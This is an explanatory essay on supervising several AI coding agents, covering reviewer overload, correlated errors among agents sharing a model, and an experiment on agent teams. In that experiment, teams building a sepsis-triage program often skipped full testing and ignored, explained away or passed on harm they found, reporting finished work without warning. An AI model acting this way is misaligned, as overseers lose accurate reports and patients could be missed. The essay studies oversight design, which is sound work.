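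Overload is hard to detect here because a reviewer can always clear the queue by checking less. Suppose five agents each finish a task every half hour, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing everything properly would take 100 minutes of work every hour. If the supervisor spends six minutes on each task instead, the queue stays short and every agent keeps working, but each task gets only 60% of the review time it needs. When a drone supervisor falls behind, drones are left waiting, whereas a reviewer who falls behind may have no queue and only more mistakes in the finished work.

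The problem will likely grow as tasks get larger. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers, found that they gave agents relatively small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. But Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

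### Agents that make the same mistake

Agents that run on the same model can share its weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. They did so substantially more often when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also did so more often.

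Shared errors make it less useful to compare one agent's work with another's. Suppose a person gives two agents the same 100 questions, each with one right and three wrong options, and checks by hand only the answers that differ. If both agents are wrong on the same four questions and choose among the wrong options at random, they will agree on about one of the four, and the person will find the other three errors. If they agree on three of the four, the person will find only one.

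*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that automated supervisors could help when human attention is scarce. They would be less useful for catching errors that several agents make at once if they ran on a model similar to the agents' own. A program that runs the code and tests the result would be a more independent check, as long as the same model did not also write the tests.

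An advantage of shared errors is that a person can find many at once. Suppose ten agents do similar tasks and the supervisor has time to check one. If their errors are independent, that check finds a tenth of them on average. If all ten have misread the same instruction, one careful check reveals the mistake in all ten. A supervisor who can't review everything might therefore benefit from checking one result thoroughly before the other agents get far.

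It is uncertain how far the multiple-choice results apply to long coding tasks, where agents can run their code and correct themselves. A fault at the model provider is a simpler common cause. If the provider's servers go down, every agent that depends on them stops, and the supervisor can see this but can do little until the service returns. A shared misunderstanding is harder to deal with because every agent keeps working and then reports that it has finished.

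### Problems that stay inside a team of agents

A supervisor can reduce their load by having one agent manage the others, so that they deal with one report instead of one from each agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a team handles safety as well as a single agent does. In their two software tasks, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

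One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. A human supervisor would presumably want to know about this conflict.

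With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and only one and five points for the two least capable. In the other software task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

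Teams in the sepsis task were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When an agent discovered harm, the team was less likely to try to fix it, and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people in groups often fail to act because each expects someone else to. Once they accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the average difference between teams and single agents fell from 24 points to four. In the recommender task, these behaviours explained much less of the difference.

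No person took part in the experiment, so it does not measure how often a supervisor would have learned of a problem. But a supervisor who relied on the team's report could easily have received eight finished modules and no warning. Management by exception depends on someone noticing the exception, and each agent mostly kept to its own module.

Making the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only sometimes. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coding agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought the teams' sepsis results back into the range of single agents, though Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. If all the agents share a misunderstanding, the one in charge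 of safety may share it too, so the supervisor still has reason to test the finished program on a few real cases.
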